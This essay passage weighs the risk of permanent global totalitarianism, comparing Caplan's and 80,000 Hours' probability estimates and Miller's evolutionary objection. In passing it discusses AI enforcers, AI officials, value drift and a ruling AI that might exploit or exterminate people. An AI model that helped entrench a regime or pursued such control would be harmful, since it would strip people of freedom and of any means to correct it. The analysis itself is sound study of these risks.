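In 2008, Caplan warned on Econlib that turning to world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could easily pave the way for a greater one, totalitarianism. Totalitarian movements have always claimed that the world faces a terrible evil and that only great sacrifices can end it. A real danger would make that claim much more persuasive.

His chapter describes how a body with one task could gradually acquire many. In his example, governments find that they can't solve environmental problems one treaty at a time, so they sign a single treaty that covers them all and use economic pressure to make the remaining countries join. Almost every industry affects the environment, so the agency that enforces the treaty ends up running much of what national governments used to run. A body that policed dangerous AI could grow in the same way, because nearly every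 organisation may come to depend on AI.

Anyone who captured such a body would inherit its surveillance system and a public used to obeying it, and the member states would already have given up the weapons it had banned. They would still have to control the body's staff and deal with whatever armed forces the member states had kept, but no foreign power could rescue their victims.

This is a dilemma, because a body strong enough to stop any state from building a doomsday weapon could probably also stop any state from resisting it. Without such a body, the world might have no defence against a black ball. Either choice could be a permanent mistake. Caplan accepts that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. He and Bostrom therefore differ mainly over how likely such dangers are and whether the world can safely wait for proof.

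Caplan thinks people underrate moderation and inaction. Countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich, while those that waged total war on it often starved. This is good evidence about economic policy, because a government that has waited too long can still change course. It is weak evidence about how to respond to an engineered virus, which might already have spread by the time everyone agreed it was dangerous.

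Bostrom thinks waiting is risky because agreements between states can take decades, while a black ball might give only days of warning. His main evidence is the Cold War, when the nuclear danger was obvious to both sides, yet they spent more than ten trillion dollars on the weapons and never agreed to get rid of them. He considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only have to switch it on. But a careful project begun in calm times might prevent frightened governments from rushing through a more dangerous one in a crisis.

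### A world body with narrow powers

A compromise would be a world body with only a few powers. Its founders could protect elections, free movement and the independence of its members from any change that voters did not endorse, and leave all other policies open. This would be a version of the society that Finnveden and colleagues describe as stable against everything except certain people's decisions. 80,000 Hours recommends research into which risks need global action and which states can handle separately.

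Countries would keep their own laws, taxes and schools, so they would still compete. As Caplan describes, this competition gives governments a reason to treat people well if people and capital can leave.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is an existing body of roughly this kind. It has inspectors but no soldiers, and by 2023 it had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles its members had declared. But it could not stop Syria, which joined in 2013, from using chemical weapons again. If a similar failure with another weapon could kill a billion people, the members would have a strong reason to give the body more power.

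Whether the body stayed limited would depend partly on who could amend its rules. A temporary majority could abolish every safeguard if a simple majority were enough to amend them, but if nobody could, the founders' mistakes would be permanent. Even unamendable rules might not hold. Honduras's constitution limited presidents to one term and prohibited any amendment to the limit. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the limit did not apply, and in 2017 President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term. An AI that interpreted the rules would be harder to bribe than a judge, but whoever could retrain or replace it could get the ruling they wanted.

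The rules would also have to define who counts as a voter, because if computer copies of people could vote, a candidate with enough chips could create a majority by copying supporters.

The body's founders would also have to decide who controlled its enforcers. If the body relied on national armies, those armies could refuse an illegal order, but a powerful state could defy the body by keeping its army at home. If the body had its own automated army, it could act against any state, but the limits on its power would depend on how secure the machines' instructions were.

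Bostrom suggests designing surveillance systems so that they work only with the permission of several independent parties. The founders could apply the same idea to weapons, for example by requiring five regional governments to approve every use of force. A would-be dictator would then have to win over all five or find a way around the controls. But a region that was secretly building a banned weapon could also block any use of force against it. Requiring only four approvals would solve that problem, though the dictator would then have one fewer government to win over. And if the same engineers maintained the machines for all five governments, he might only have to win over the engineers.

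### Caplan's 5 per cent

Caplan's chapter puts the probability that a world totalitarian government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand at 5 per cent. He did not calculate this from data and acknowledged that it involved guesswork, but he thought a number would show others exactly what they disagreed with. He also explained how certain conditions would change the estimate.

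| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in a thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to decide | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

If Caplan is consistent, he must put the chance that the world will become one country at about 20 per cent or less. A 20 per cent chance, multiplied by his 25 per cent risk in that case, already gives his whole 5 per cent.

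If the number of countries never falls, then almost by definition no totalitarian government has united the world. The figures therefore do not show that keeping countries separate would reduce the risk from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The 25 per cent figure also includes any world united by a totalitarian state's conquest, although Caplan thought conquest unlikely.

Caplan's figures for genetic screening reflect his view that the main threat to totalitarian regimes is people inside the ruling party who secretly doubt its ideas and later rise to the top, as Gorbachev did. Ordinary surveillance does little to expose them, but a government that could screen for a tendency towards critical thinking could keep them out of the party. AI officials who never doubted the ruler would solve the same problem, so by Caplan's reasoning they should also raise the probability, though he gave no figure for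 that.

### The 80,000 Hours calculation

80,000 Hours estimates the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century by multiplying three probabilities, which are also judgements:

- a 25 per cent chance that AI or other technologies will make it technically possible to entrench a regime permanently;
- a 25 per cent chance that a leader or group will try to use them for this;
- a 5 per cent chance that they will gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

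The product is 0.3125 per cent (1 in 320), which 80,000 Hours rounds to 0.3 per cent, or about 1 in 330. The third figure is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. The next table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Change | Overall risk | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31% | 1 in 320 |
| Technically possible: 75% instead of 25% | 0.94% | 1 in 107 |
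| Somebody tries: 75% instead of 25% | 0.94% | 1 in 107 |
| Success: 25% instead of 5% | 1.6% | 1 in 64 |
| Success: 1% instead of 5% | 0.06% | 1 in 1,600 |
| All three doubled | 2.5% | 1 in 40 |

The chance of success starts so low that it could increase twentyfold, while the other two could at most quadruple. There is also very little evidence about it, since nobody has ever tried to entrench a regime with this technology.

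The calculation seems to assume a single attempt. If ten rulers tried during the century and each independently had a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 40 per cent, and the overall risk would be 2.5 per cent. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because the rulers would get in one another's way and the first failure might frighten other governments into taking precautions.

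It also leaves out some of what 80,000 Hours is worried about. A regime would not need a decisive advantage over the rest of the world to entrench itself in one large country, so 0.3 per cent is too low as an estimate of the chance that some country becomes permanently totalitarian.

Caplan's estimate of 5 per cent covers a thousand years, ten times as long as this one. If the risk is the same in every century, his estimate works out at about 0.5 per cent per century, so the two are close. Their closeness is only weak evidence that either is right, because both rest on personal judgement, they define the outcome differently, and 80,000 Hours had read Caplan's work.

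### Factors that rise together

Multiplying the three probabilities is correct only if the second is estimated assuming that the technology exists, and the third assuming that it exists and somebody is using it. An easy mistake is to estimate each one separately, as an average over all the ways the century might go. The product can then be badly wrong, because a single advance in AI could raise all three probabilities by making permanent rule possible, tempting more people to try it, and giving whoever tried first a larger lead.

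Take a case in which AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technically possible | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| Somebody tries | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| They succeed | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| All three | 1.8% | 0.0025% | 0.91% |

The three factors average out to the values that 80,000 Hours uses, and multiplying those averages gives 0.31 per cent. The true risk in this example is 0.91 per cent, almost three times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the fast case. Someone who learned that progress was going to be fast should raise their estimate to 1.8 per cent.

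The factors could also move in opposite directions. If technology that made permanent rule possible also alarmed every government, attempts might become more common but less likely to succeed. Multiplying the averages would then overstate the risk. Separate estimates for fast and slow progress would be more informative than a single product and would show which disagreements mattered most.

### Miller's evolutionary objection

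The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, in *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* (2022), doubts that such a state is possible. He argues that a regime that was permanent on an evolutionary timescale would have to last for tens of thousands of generations. As long as its subjects reproduced, they would evolve, and any inherited trait that helped people resist or exploit the system would spread. The ruling family would change too. Dynasties usually lose their founder's qualities within a few generations, because chance determines which genes each child inherits and the children of exceptional people tend to be less exceptional.

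Miller argues that a ruling AI would face the same problem. If its goals and behaviour never changed, its subjects would eventually find its weaknesses, just as gazelles would outrun a cheetah that had stopped evolving. If it did adapt, its goals would change too, so the original regime would not be permanent.

Miller asked for a plausible account of how oppression could last for more than a hundred generations, or about 2,500 years. For Caplan's estimate, a regime has to last only a thousand years, or about 40 generations, which it could do long before evolution had much effect. Miller's objection therefore applies mainly to claims about millions of years.

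Evolution might also help the regime. A trait spreads only if the people who have it leave more descendants, and rebels whom the state kills or imprisons usually leave fewer. One reader replied to Miller that a world government could engineer its subjects' genes to make them docile, or sterilise everyone and decide who could have children. Experience with animals suggests that breeding for docility can work within ten generations, which would take about 250 years in humans. From 1959 Soviet scientists bred silver foxes by choosing the tamest in each generation, and by the tenth, 18 per cent of the pups were eager for human contact.

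The same reader pointed out that animals' bodies have controlled their own cells for hundreds of millions of years, although any cell can escape that control by becoming cancerous. The comparison only partly supports the idea that a dictator could keep control permanently, since about one person in five develops cancer and bodies also wear out. Species survive partly because each new body starts from a single cell, and a regime might similarly keep resetting its AI to a tested original.

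Another participant suggested that AI might change too fast for human evolution to matter. A system that improved its defences every week would improve them about 1,300 times in one human generation. Miller answered that anything so adaptable could not keep its goals fixed. But methods can change while goals stay the same. A chess program can learn new openings for years with winning as its only goal. Miller's objection therefore depends less on biology than on whether a system that runs a state could also learn so much without its goals changing. This is the problem of value drift, which nobody has solved.

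Miller also argued that the Chinese Communist Party was a poor model for a permanent regime, because it had changed its policies more dramatically over the past century than most democracies had. One reader replied that the party had never given up its claim to unlimited power. Miller was talking about policy and the reader about power, and a party can reverse its economic policy and still be impossible to vote out.

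Miller's question about motives is harder to answer, because a ruler who no longer needed people's labour would gain little by keeping billions of them under guard for thousands of years. One reader compared such people to farm animals, which humans could probably exploit forever. Miller replied that humans would stop raising animals once they could grow meat more cheaply without them. He thinks an AI that exploited people would likewise eventually find a more efficient way to get what it had wanted from them, and that the danger would then be extinction. A human dictator might still want subjects to admire or fear him, but he would not need eight billion.
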